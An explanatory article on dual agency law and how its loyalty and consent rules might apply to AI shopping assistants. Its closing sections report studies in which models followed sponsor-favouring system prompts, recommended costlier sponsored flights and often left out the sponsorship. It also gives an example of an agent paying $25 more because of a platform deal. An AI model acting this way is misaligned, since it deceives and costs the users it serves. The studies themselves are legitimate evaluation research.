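# Dual agency law and AI assistants that serve conflicting parties

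## What does the law require of an agent who acts for both sides?

Agency law governs people and companies that act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers, stockbrokers and real-estate brokers. Dual agency is when an agent acts for two parties with opposed interests in the same transaction, such as when one broker represents both the seller and the buyer of a house. American law forbids this unless both parties give informed consent, and some states forbid real-estate brokers from doing it even with consent.

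Dual agency law has a new application in AI assistants, which use language models to answer questions, search, bargain and buy for their users. The business that offers an assistant has its own interests, and the other party to a deal may be using the same model. Whether software, or the company behind it, can legally be an agent is a separate question. The rules developed for human intermediaries and are easiest to understand in that context.

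### The duty of loyalty

The standard definition of agency comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agency exists when two people agree that one of them, the legal agent, will act for the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The legal agent may be a company. A legal agent represents the principal in dealings with outsiders, which is more than supplying a service. DeMott points out in *Disloyal Agents* (2007) that a stockbroker is a legal agent but a garage mechanic is not.

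The Restatement is written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics, and it binds a court only if that court adopts it. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke, compares the Restatements to the treatises that dominate other fields and credits them with drawing the states' rules together. She was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, so she has an interest in its standing. Seven states have codified much of agency law, and courts there often reach the same results as courts elsewhere.

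Under the general duty of loyalty in Section 8.01, a legal agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". Section 8.02 adds that a legal agent may not use the position to take a material benefit from an outsider. In the Restatement's example, a horse's owner pays a jockey $500 to ride. A gambler who has backed the horse promises the jockey $5,000 for a win, nobody tells the owner, and the horse wins. The jockey has breached the duty even though jockey and owner both wanted to win. DeMott explains that the owner may also have wanted to spare the horse for later races, and that a jockey with $5,000 at stake may read the owner's instructions differently.

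In any transaction connected with the agency, section 8.03 bars a legal agent from dealing with their principal "as or on behalf of an adverse party". A broker who secretly buys a client's house deals *as* an adverse party, which is self-dealing, while a broker who sells the house to another client deals *on behalf of* an adverse party, which is dual agency. DeMott notes that some courts make an exception for ministerial acts, meaning tasks done for the other side that need no judgment, discretion or skill.

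New York's highest court gave the reason for the rule in *Murray v. Beard* (1886). A timber broker learned that a shipping company was about to build a pier and would need many piles. The broker got each of the dealers in New York and Brooklyn to promise twenty-five cents a pile for securing the sale, without telling them about one another. One dealer won the contract and refused to pay. The court sided with the dealer, holding that someone with such conflicting duties "must necessarily be unfaithful to one or the other" and forfeits any claim to a commission. It also ruled against the broker on the separate ground that the broker had done nothing visible to earn the money.

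### What makes consent valid

Section 8.06 lifts the prohibition if the principal consents, and it sets conditions on how the legal agent obtains that consent:

- The legal agent must act in good faith.
- The legal agent must disclose all material facts that they know, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. They may leave out what the principal already knows or has shown no wish to hear.
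- The legal agent must otherwise deal fairly with the principal.
- The consent must concern a specific act or transaction, or a specified type of transaction that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

According to DeMott, open-ended advance consent to disloyalty has no effect, so a clause in a listing contract that lets the broker act for anyone at all would fail the last condition. A clause that lets the broker sell the seller's house to a buyer whom the broker also represents covers a specific enough type of transaction. The broker must still explain what the seller gives up by signing it and what the broker stands to gain.

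The principal must also have actually consented. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) rejects the defence that the principal would have agreed if asked, because legal agents could then act first and hope that things turned out well. Courts sometimes infer consent from trade practice. A photographer who specialised in babies lost a suit against her stock-photo agency for taking on other people's baby pictures, because she knew that such agencies offer customers a choice of images. But a trade custom of self-dealing does not bind a principal who is unaware of it, and consent to one kind of disloyalty does not cover another. DeMott compares this to injury law, where someone who agrees to a fist fight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off.

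The parties can also avoid the duty, with less disclosure, by agreeing at the outset that some of what the legal agent does lies outside the agency. Auction houses, for example, reserve a right in their contracts with sellers to cancel a sale that might expose the house to liability, such as one with a doubtful attribution, and courts have upheld cancellations that hurt the seller. DeMott observes that such an agreement can hold even when one side has withheld material facts. Whether a clause is valid despite such nondisclosure can therefore depend on whether it narrows the agency or excuses disloyalty within it.

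Even with valid consent, a legal agent who acts for more than one principal in a deal between them owes each of them good faith and fair dealing under section 8.06(2). The agent must also tell each principal that they act for the other, and disclose all other facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgment. Taken alone, this duty of disclosure would make the job impossible. The lowest price a seller would take, for example, would strongly affect a buyer's judgment, but section 8.05 forbids a legal agent to use a principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes.

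An English firm of solicitors faced this conflict in *Hilton v. Barker Booth & Eastwood*, which the House of Lords decided in 2005 and which DeMott recounts. The firm acted for both a property developer who was selling a site and the buyer, a long-standing client. The buyer had recently left prison after a fraud conviction, and the firm itself had lent him the deposit. It did not tell the developer either fact. Loyalty to the developer required the firm to disclose the conviction, but loyalty to the buyer forbade it. If an agent can avoid this conflict, it is through the exception for facts that a principal does not wish to hear. Both sides can agree beforehand that the legal agent will keep certain things from each of them, and real-estate consent forms are largely agreements of this sort.

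### Remedies

A principal whose legal agent has been disloyal has more remedies than the victim of an ordinary breach of contract. The principal may be able to rescind (cancel) the resulting contract, whether it was made with the legal agent or an outsider. The principal can claim damages for a loss, and need only show that the disloyalty was a substantial factor in causing it. The legal agent must surrender any profit from the disloyalty, and may also have to forfeit commission or salary.

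Unlike damages, the other remedies generally do not depend on a loss. In *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth & Co.*, a 2003 federal appeals decision, a banker had worked on four deals during his last eighteen months at a small investment bank. On three of them, he accepted investment opportunities from clients for his own account without telling the bank. He argued that his deals had made the bank money overall. The court ordered him to give up the gains. It also held that he could lose his entire pay for the eighteen months, even though he had acted honestly on the fourth deal, because the bank had not paid him deal by deal.

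DeMott defends this severity as a deterrent. Disloyalty is easy to hide and the harm it causes is hard to prove, so a legal agent who had to pay only for proven harm might gamble that none would be proven. Some courts are less strict and limit forfeiture when the agent's work was worth more than the damage. A 2017 Connecticut decision that DeMott cites, which relied on the Restatement, leaves forfeiture to the judge's discretion.

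### One broker and one house

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $480,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $520,000, but neither knows the other's limit. One broker represents both and earns 5% of the price. Any price between the limits leaves both better off than no sale, so they are bargaining over how to divide the $40,000 difference.

| Outcome | Seller's gain above $480,000 | Buyer's saving below $520,000 | Broker's pay |
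|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's own buyer pays $480,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
| Broker's own buyer pays $500,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Broker's own buyer pays $520,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Another broker's client pays $520,000, commission split evenly | $40,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The broker's pay varies by $2,000 across the whole price range, while a failed sale costs the broker at least $24,000. If a buyer offers $490,000, the seller might hold out for $510,000, at the risk of losing the buyer and keeping a house worth $480,000 to them. On average, the seller gains by holding out as long as the chance of losing the buyer is below two in three, but the broker gains only if that chance is below about 4%.

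A broker who represents only the seller has this bias too, since their commission also depends on closing. Acting for both sides also gives the broker a reason to prefer one buyer over another. The broker earns $24,000 by selling to their own client at the bottom of the range, but only $13,000 by selling to someone else's client at the top. Steering the sale to their own client therefore earns the broker $11,000 more and costs the seller $40,000.

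The broker also knows from the two clients that the seller would accept $480,000 and the buyer would pay $520,000. The broker may not reveal either figure to the other client, or the reasons behind it, such as the seller already paying for a second house. But the buyer is entitled to know about a leaking roof, because it affects what the house is worth. So the broker can pass on facts about the house and carry offers between the clients, but cannot do what a negotiator is hired to do, which is advise a client on how much further the other side will go.

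An agent who knows both sides' limits may also be tempted to pocket the difference. Warren Seavey, who later drafted the second Restatement of Agency, bought a house in Nebraska in 1926 and unknowingly offered $500 more than the owner's minimum. The man handling the sale kept the $500. DeMott finds this disloyal whether the man was acting for the seller, the buyer or both.

### Consent forms, bans and neutral brokers

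State legislatures have turned these principles into rules for brokers, and the rules differ a good deal. Maine allows dual agency with the informed written consent of all parties. Under the Maine Revised Statutes' section *Disclosed dual agent*, the law presumes consent to be informed if the client signs an agreement that contains:

- a description of the transactions in which the brokerage will act for both sides;
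- a statement that it represents two clients with adverse interests and that its duties are limited;
- a statement that it may pass on any relevant information except the seller's willingness to take less, the buyer's willingness or ability to pay more, confidential negotiating strategy, and either side's motives;
- a statement that the client may refuse;
- a statement that the client consents voluntarily and has read and understood the agreement.

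California also permits dual agency if both parties consent after full disclosure, the California Supreme Court said in *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Company* (2016). Its default rule on confidential information is the opposite of Maine's. Section 2079.21 of the California Civil Code bars a dual agent from passing on either client's confidential information without that client's express permission. This includes finances, motives, bargaining position and other personal information that may affect the price, such as a seller's willingness to accept less than the asking price or a buyer's willingness to pay more than they have offered. Until 2019 the bar covered only the clients' price limits, according to the California Association of Realtors' *Quick Guide Dual Agency Disclosure Guide*. Yet under the state's standard disclosure form, which FindLaw reproduces, the agent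 owes both seller and buyer a fiduciary duty of "utmost care, integrity, honesty, and loyalty". It is hard to see how a broker can be loyal to either client on price while withholding the other's price limit, the most useful information the broker has.

Florida and Colorado prohibit dual agency. Florida's legislature "expressly revoked" disclosed dual agency (Florida Statutes, *Purpose*, 2024), and a licensee may not act as a dual agent, disclosed or undisclosed (*Authorized brokerage relationships*, 2025). Colorado forbids brokers to establish dual agency with any seller, landlord, buyer or tenant (Colorado Revised Statutes, *Dual agent*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2021), which wants dual agency banned everywhere, counted eight states with an effective ban, though published lists differ.

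Under a ban of this kind, one person can still handle both sides. Both states let a broker work as a transaction broker, defined in the Colorado Revised Statutes (2024) as someone who helps the parties reach a deal without being an agent or advocate for either. Florida presumes that a residential broker has this role unless the broker discloses otherwise. According to the Florida Realtors (2025), buyer and seller both give up their right to the broker's undivided loyalty, although the broker still owes them honesty and may not work to the detriment of one for the other. In Colorado, a transaction broker may not reveal that a buyer would pay more unless all parties give informed consent. In the house sale above, the same broker could therefore still handle both sides, knowing the same secrets and earning the same commission. The clients would have no claim to the broker's loyalty and would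 not have been led to expect it.

### Is the consent real?

Michael Drouillard, who sold property for nearly seven years before going to law school, doubts that clients meaningfully consent to dual agency. In *A Critique of the British Columbia Residential Real Estate Brokerage Industry's Use*, Drouillard (2011) examined the brochure and forms that brokers in the province used. These documents described how the broker's duties would shrink, but not that the broker would collect both halves of the commission or that a client could decline. The brochure also referred to clients who "find" themselves in a dual agency before anyone had asked for their consent.

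Drouillard also argues that the choice is hardly free. Most Canadian homes sell through the Multiple Listing Service, a shared database that only brokers can enter directly, so a seller more or less needs a broker, and brokers use the same standard forms. A buyer who refuses after seeing the house will probably end up with no representation, because another broker would have to fight the listing broker for a share of the commission.

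The objection has some force in court. In *Dismuke v. Edina Realty*, a 1993 Minnesota class action, the court found a brokerage's disclosure inadequate under the common law even though it met the statute's requirements. The ruling left the firm open to a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars in commissions. Maine's list addresses one of Drouillard's complaints, since clients there must read that they may refuse. But it doesn't mention the double commission, and knowing about that would surely affect a seller's judgment.

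Defenders of dual agency reply that clients are worse off without it. In Inman News' *Dual agency and 'double-dipping' still risky business* (2011), some argued that buyers and sellers cannot always find representation at separate brokerages, and that one firm can serve both if it discloses the relationship and fulfils its duties. The laws of Florida and Colorado lend this some support, since a transaction broker's client has fewer rights than the client of a properly disclosed dual agent. Defenders still need evidence that disclosure protects people.

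### What happens to house prices

The best evidence of that kind comes from Hawaii, where a 1984 law required agents to disclose dual agency to both parties in writing. *The Impact of Dual Agency* (Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) studied about 2,000 home sales from before the law and about 2,000 from after it. It used hedonic models, which estimate how much each feature of a house contributes to its price, to account for differences between the houses. Dual agency lowered the sale price by 8.0% before the law and by 1.4% after it. On a $500,000 house, those are losses of $40,000 and $7,000. Homes sold through dual agency also sold faster, by 8.5% before the law and 8.1% after it.

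The large drop suggests that even imperfect disclosure changes what brokers do or what sellers tolerate. But Gardiner and colleagues counted any sale in which both agents worked for the same firm, so their figures include deals between two salespeople as well as deals with a single broker acting for both sides. Comparing two periods in one state also cannot fully separate the law's effect from other changes in the market, or from a change in the kinds of sellers who accepted dual agency once they knew about it.

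A far larger and more recent analysis, Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026), examined only dual agency in which one individual represented both sides. It used about 6.8 million American sales from 2023 to 2025 and compared the median ratio of sale price to estimated value with and without a shared agent. The estimates were Zillow's own, made three months before each sale and adjusted for local price movements. Shared-agent sales made up 4.7% of the sample and cost the seller about $2,165 each. That is under half a percent of a $500,000 price, much closer to the loss in Hawaii after its law than before. Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, told the trade outlet RISMedia that the direction of the results was unsurprising but that the billion-dollar totals rest on very strong assumptions. RISMedia's report, *Zillow Claims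 Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion* (Garza, 2026), adds that Zillow is far from an objective party in the wider dispute over how homes reach the market.

The timing of dual-agency sales is ambiguous evidence of brokers' motives. *Dual Agency Representation* (Brastow and Waller, 2013) found that these sales cluster near the beginning and end of the seller's contract with the broker. An early sale may mean that the broker already had the right buyer waiting, or that the broker never looked for a better one. A late sale looks more like an attempt by the broker to close a deal before losing the listing.

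Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2014) found no overall effect on price in 10,888 sales on Long Island between 2004 and 2007, and little evidence that a ban would leave people better off. But two opposing distortions offset each other in that average. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?* (2009), describes them as strategic pricing, which shifts money from the buyer to the seller, and pressuring the seller, which does the reverse. An average near zero is somewhat reassuring to a legislator deciding whether to ban dual agency, but not to a buyer who overpaid, and the agent owes a duty of loyalty to each principal separately.

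## Is an AI assistant, or the company behind it, an agent in law?

Unlike the intermediaries described so far, an AI assistant is neither a person nor a company, and American law does not treat it as a legal agent, however much it does for its user. Only the platform that offers the assistant or the provider that supplies the model could owe the user a duty of loyalty, and lawyers disagree about whether either does.

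### Software as an instrument

Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a program cannot be a principal or a legal agent; at present, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that a legal agent must be a person, able to hold rights and owe obligations. A program can do neither, so the law classes it with typewriters and fax machines. This requirement has little to do with intelligence. A child too young to be bound by a contract can still make one as an adult's agent, because a child is a person. On this reasoning, making a model more capable does not bring it closer to being a legal agent.

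Legislation on electronic commerce treats software the same way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract without human review. But DeMott notes that the Act's official commentary describes such a program as the tool of the person using it. That person generally bears the consequences when the program malfunctions, even in unexpected ways.

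Under the rule, companies keep their own duties when they automate the work. If a real-estate brokerage uses an AI agent to negotiate for a seller, the software is the brokerage's tool, and the brokerage owes the seller the same loyalty as if a salesperson had negotiated. It is unclear whose tool the software is when a consumer books a hotel through an assistant on a phone, because the consumer uses it to book the room and the company behind the assistant uses it to provide a booking service.

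The rule may not be permanent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes it as an apparent consensus but points out that the words "at present" leave room for change. The Restatement also cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who wanted the law to treat some programs as agents. Kolt discusses a compromise, a sliding scale on which the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman objects that agency law is least helpful when software is most autonomous. A principal is not liable for what an agent does outside its authority, so agency law would shift responsibility from the user to the software. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that software has no assets to pay damages with.

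### The elements of agency applied to a company

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, a company is a user's agent if both assent to the company acting on the user's behalf and subject to the user's right of control. A court can infer all this from how the two behave, without a written contract.

Suppose a user saves a credit card in an assistant and tells it to book the best hotel in Chicago for under $200 a night. The instruction shows the user's assent, but the company's assent is harder to establish. The company never considered this booking, and it can argue that it agreed only to supply software, as a garage agrees only to repair a car. But if it advertises that its assistant will book hotels for people, and has built the assistant to accept their instructions and spend their money, a court could reasonably find that it has agreed to act for them. The case for agency is weaker if the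 assistant only recommends hotels, since it then does not deal with anyone on the user's behalf.

Stern, a technology lawyer, and Greenwood, who researches AI transactions at Stanford, similarly argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company operating software that makes purchases may be its customer's legal agent. They expect a court to look at how the customer set up the software and what terms the customer accepted. Their argument depends on reading the company's conduct as agreement to represent the customer.

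They also suggest that apparent authority may matter. This doctrine applies when a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone is authorised to act for the principal. It might allow the hotel to hold the user to the booking, but it is a poor basis for a duty of loyalty because it exists to protect outsiders such as the hotel.

A provider that only sells a platform access to its model is unlikely to be the user's legal agent, because it has usually promised the user nothing and may not know that the user exists. But many providers also run their own assistants, and they cannot rely on this argument when they deal with users directly. OpenAI, for example, has added a checkout to its chatbot, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

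### How much control the user needs

Paying someone, or benefiting from their work, does not make them a legal agent. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 federal appeals case that DeMott describes, a company had paid a website's operator $8,000 in sponsorship. A woman sued them both after the site accused her of owning looted paintings. The court held that the operator was not the sponsor's agent, because the sponsor had no right to control what the site published. Likewise, a subscription to an AI assistant does little to show that the assistant, or the company behind it, is the subscriber's agent.

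Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies because, in their view, an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. They would therefore have a statute or regulation impose the duty, with agency law as its template.

The requirement they describe is stricter than the Restatement's. A comment to section 1.01 describes the right of control as the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. A homeowner can do all three with a broker without directing the broker's working day. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant told to get a document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. The boss never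 mentioned couriers, but the assistant probably had the authority to choose one. The user of an AI agent can also set a goal, look at the result and withdraw permission.

Assessing the agent's performance is harder for the user. Someone booked into a $190 hotel doesn't know whether the assistant passed over a better one at $150, and usually cannot read the system prompt that might explain why. But a seller doesn't know which buyers a broker never called, either. The law imposes a duty of loyalty partly because principals cannot check everything, so it would be strange if a user's inability to check prevented the duty from arising.

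*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, raises a different problem with control, which is that several parties shape what the AI agent does. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds tools and standing instructions, and the user types a request. The paper concludes that the principal is indeterminate and that no single company fits the role of legal agent.

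This conclusion depends on treating the AI system as the would-be agent. If the platform is the legal agent, the user who engaged it is the principal, and the platform does its job through the model and its tools. A brokerage also works through salespeople and contractors, and follows internal policies that its clients never see. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agency often involves organisations and sub-agents, and that the law handles this by treating each link as a separate principal-agent relationship. A court could take the same approach to an AI platform.

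Their argument is more persuasive about proof. If an assistant books a bad hotel, the cause might be the model's training, the platform's system prompt or misleading text on the hotel's website. A user without access to the companies' records may be unable to tell which. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing the duties by statute, as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does among advisers, broker-dealers and custodians.

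### Arranging a deal without owing loyalty

A company can arrange a transaction for a customer without owing the customer a duty of loyalty. The UK Supreme Court held this in August 2025 in *Johnson v FirstRand Bank* and two related cases, in which car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commission from the lenders. The Court of Appeal had held that the dealers owed the customers fiduciary duties. The Supreme Court disagreed because the dealers had not undertaken to put the customers' interests first. The dealer, the customer and the lender were each pursuing their own interests, and a dealer who offers to find a loan is still trying to sell a car.

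Marcus Johnson still recovered the commission on his loan, under consumer credit legislation. The court found his relationship with the lender unfair, partly because the commission made up 55% of the total charge for credit and partly because the paperwork concealed the dealer's ties to the lender. He could get a remedy without a duty of loyalty only because a statute provided it.

The decision does not bind American courts, though they also ask whether the intermediary agreed to act for the customer. A shop's own AI assistant is much like the car dealer, since customers know the shop wants to sell them something. An independent assistant that offers to search every shop for the best price is more like a buyer's broker. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which orders goods from other merchants on behalf of Amazon's customers, falls between the two, because Amazon competes with those merchants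 but is not the seller in these purchases.

### What terms of service can change

Stern and Greenwood have seen terms of service that declare an agency relationship, and they think that accepting some fiduciary duties could help a company win customers' trust. They suggest that companies wanting to avoid those duties could act as independent contractors, provided that the product really works that way. Even this may not be enough, since many lawyers and brokers are both independent contractors and legal agents. Under section 1.02 of the Restatement, the label that the parties choose does not determine whether their relationship is an agency.

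Terms that limit the job itself are likely to be more effective. A company can agree to do less, as auction houses do when they reserve a right to cancel sales. It might promise only to show offers from its commercial partners and leave the choice to the user. A court has good reason to respect that limit if the assistant keeps to it. If the company advertises that its assistant finds the best deal anywhere and books it without asking, its conduct contradicts its terms.

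Disclaimers of liability can affect who pays when something goes wrong, but they do not settle whether an agency exists. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that companies can disclaim responsibility for transactions between users and merchants, but that a court might find a clause placing the whole burden on users unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. It also reads the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as letting people cancel some automated purchases if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. A company cannot remove this right in its terms, so it has a reason to ask users to confirm purchases. Confirmation also gives users more control, which strengthens the case for agency, while leaving the company fewer decisions to make on their behalf.

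### Agency law as a guide to design

Other scholars use agency law without claiming that it applies, so their approaches do not need a court to find that an AI company is a legal agent. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, treats it as an "analytic lens". Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Both approaches depend on a similarity between delegating to a person and delegating to software. In both cases, whoever delegates a task knows less than the person or software that carries it out and cannot spell out every wish in advance.

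Kolt disagrees with Desai and Riedl about how well the solutions carry over to AI agents. Kolt doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, will work on software that operates at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt also wants AI agents to be loyal to a broader set of social interests as well as to their users, which goes beyond the loyalty a broker owes a client. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, arguing that software interfaces can restrict what an AI agent can do, possibly more effectively than the law disciplines a person. But they find that computer science lacks an account of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add one when they train models to behave well. Such training might prevent some disloyalty, but on its own it would not give an overcharged user a legal claim against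 anyone.

### The AI AGENT Act

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create that claim. Their proposed duty would cover only what a company does with authority a user has delegated to its AI agent, and would apply first in sectors such as health care and finance. They model it on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a firm a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

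The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner's office released as a discussion draft that June, covers more sectors but only certain uses. It applies to a "custodial user agent", defined as software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. Such a platform has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An AI agent that shops on a major retail site for its user would qualify, but an assistant that only answers questions would not.

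The draft forbids the software to manage a user's affairs in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This wording is awkward because the custodial user agent is the software, which gains nothing from a sale, and the draft defines the company that offers it separately. Read literally, the ban would not cover an assistant that steers its user to an expensive hotel to earn the company a commission. Two neighbouring clauses probably would, since one bans reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and the other bans conduct that goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The company must take reasonable measures to ensure that its software complies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the Act and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

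Warner introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. It was then pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The firm notes that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, so even if it passed, courts would still have to decide that under existing law.

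### What section 8.03 would mean in each case

If the company is the user's legal agent, section 8.03 applies to it as it does to a broker. A company that books the user into its own hotel deals as an adverse party. If it also represents someone else's hotel in the booking, it deals on behalf of an adverse party. In both cases the company needs the user's informed consent, and a blanket clause in the terms of service is not enough. Without valid consent, the company might have to give up its commission even if the user paid a fair price.

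If the software is only the user's tool, section 8.03 does not apply to the company. The user is bound by the booking and must rely on contract and consumer protection law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite concerned exaggerated marketing claims rather than conflicts of interest.

If a statute creates the duty, the answer depends on its wording. Warner's draft does not specifically forbid acting for both sides. An AI agent that served both a buyer and a seller would comply as long as it did not breach one of the general duties, for example by causing either of them foreseeable harm. If it did breach one, the user's consent would not be a defence, because the draft does not allow users to waive these duties in any form. A user could not agree to accept the disadvantages of an AI company's divided loyalty, the way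 a house seller can with a broker.

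## What happens when an assistant serves both its user and its platform?

A platform with a shopping assistant can profit from its users' purchases by selling them its own goods or by charging other merchants for recommending theirs. If the platform is the user's legal agent, favouring its own goods is self-dealing, and secretly taking a merchant's money resembles the jockey's bargain with the gambler, which section 8.02 forbids. The platform becomes a dual agent only if it has also agreed to represent the merchant, for instance by promising to find buyers on the merchant's terms. A merchant that only buys advertising is not a principal, just as the website's sponsor was not in *Batzel v. Smith*.

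One platform can have several of these interests at once. In May 2026 Amazon moved the features of "Buy for Me" into Alexa for Shopping, which recommends and buys products using a customer's shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon has its own products and advertising partners to promote, and that it does not tell users how the assistant weighs these against the alternatives. They show that Amazon has a reason to steer users but offer no evidence that it does.

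### A $25 loss

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. An AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller.

Suppose the platform earns a 4% commission, or $18, on the deal, and the user pays $25 more than the cheaper seller charges for the same item. The favoured seller keeps $432 from a sale it would otherwise have lost, and the cheaper seller loses a customer. Like a broker who steers a house sale to their own client, the platform gains less than its principal loses.

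The user sees a purchase $50 under the limit and has no reason to complain. To find out about the $425 offer, they would have to repeat the search they delegated. Riedl and Desai note that AI companies generally train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that even this disloyal purchase seems helpful and harmless.

If the platform is a legal agent, a user who discovered the cheaper offer might recover the $25 or the $18 commission, but neither is worth a lawsuit. Across a million such purchases, users would lose $25 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to achieve little because each user's loss is so small. They also propose requiring companies to report incidents to the FTC when an AI agent causes financial damage or departs seriously from a user's instructions.

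An AI agent can also cost its user money without the platform profiting. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, the agent chooses the more expensive of two identical record players because its seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the model's training taught it to favour. A human agent who did this would also be disloyal, because the money belongs to the principal.

### Instructions the user does not see

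A platform can carry out its deal with a seller by adding one line to the system prompt that asks the model to prefer certain sellers. The model receives this line together with the user's request, and developers generally train their models to give the system prompt priority when it conflicts with that request.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's instructions first, those from the business building on the model second, and the user's third. Businesses and users can override most of the guidelines, although OpenAI wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this chain of command by arguing that if OpenAI instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would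 be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A revision in October 2026 made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Model Spec, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

The ranking suits a shop's own assistant because the customer can tell that it represents the shop. Riedl and Desai describe an example from the February 2025 Model Spec in which a customer asks about a competitor's product and the assistant offers to discuss the shop's similar products instead. They object when the same ranking governs an assistant that offers to shop for the user, because a hidden preference for certain sellers means the assistant is no longer working entirely for that user.

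But an assistant can rank the business above the user and still be loyal to the user. A brokerage's salespeople also put the firm's policies before a client's wishes, which is harmless as long as those policies require loyalty to the client. If the platform is the legal agent and the model is its tool, the platform breaches its duty when it tells the model to prefer the paying seller, and the ranking makes the model more likely to follow that instruction.

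### Flights at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily models comply with a system prompt that favours sponsors. The prompt, written for a flight-booking assistant, suggested but did not require that it prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much. They tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user (privileged or disadvantaged).

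Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and Wu and colleagues recorded what the model said if it brought up a sponsored alternative. These are the results for five of the newer models:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Described the sponsored flight more favourably |
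|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 93–97% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | 53–77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 18–51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 3–34% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–4% |

The last two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and the ranges reflect different users and reasoning levels. Claude 4.5 Opus usually recommended the cheaper flight and almost never talked up the sponsored one, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Its users would have lost the least money but had the least chance to give informed consent. Across all the models tested, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight.

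The size of the commission had little consistent effect on what the models recommended, whereas a human broker has more reason to favour a deal the more it pays. A cap on commissions would therefore do little to change how a model responds to a biased system prompt, though it would give platforms less reason to write one. The user's apparent wealth mattered more than the size of the commission. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of privileged users and 49% of disadvantaged ones.

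Instructing the models to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably fix the problem either. When Wu and colleagues put this instruction in the system prompt, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A platform that wants its assistant to be loyal to customers therefore has to test the assistant as well as instruct it.

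An AI agent's choices also depend on whom it is told it serves. Earlier experiments found that AI agents are less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored". *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma (2026) found this effect to be weaker when the system prompt names a booking platform as the agent's principal.

### A request that protects the user

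Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on ten models with freely downloadable weights and on two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. When Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message for a neutral table comparing every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1% for the ten models and to zero for the OpenAI models.

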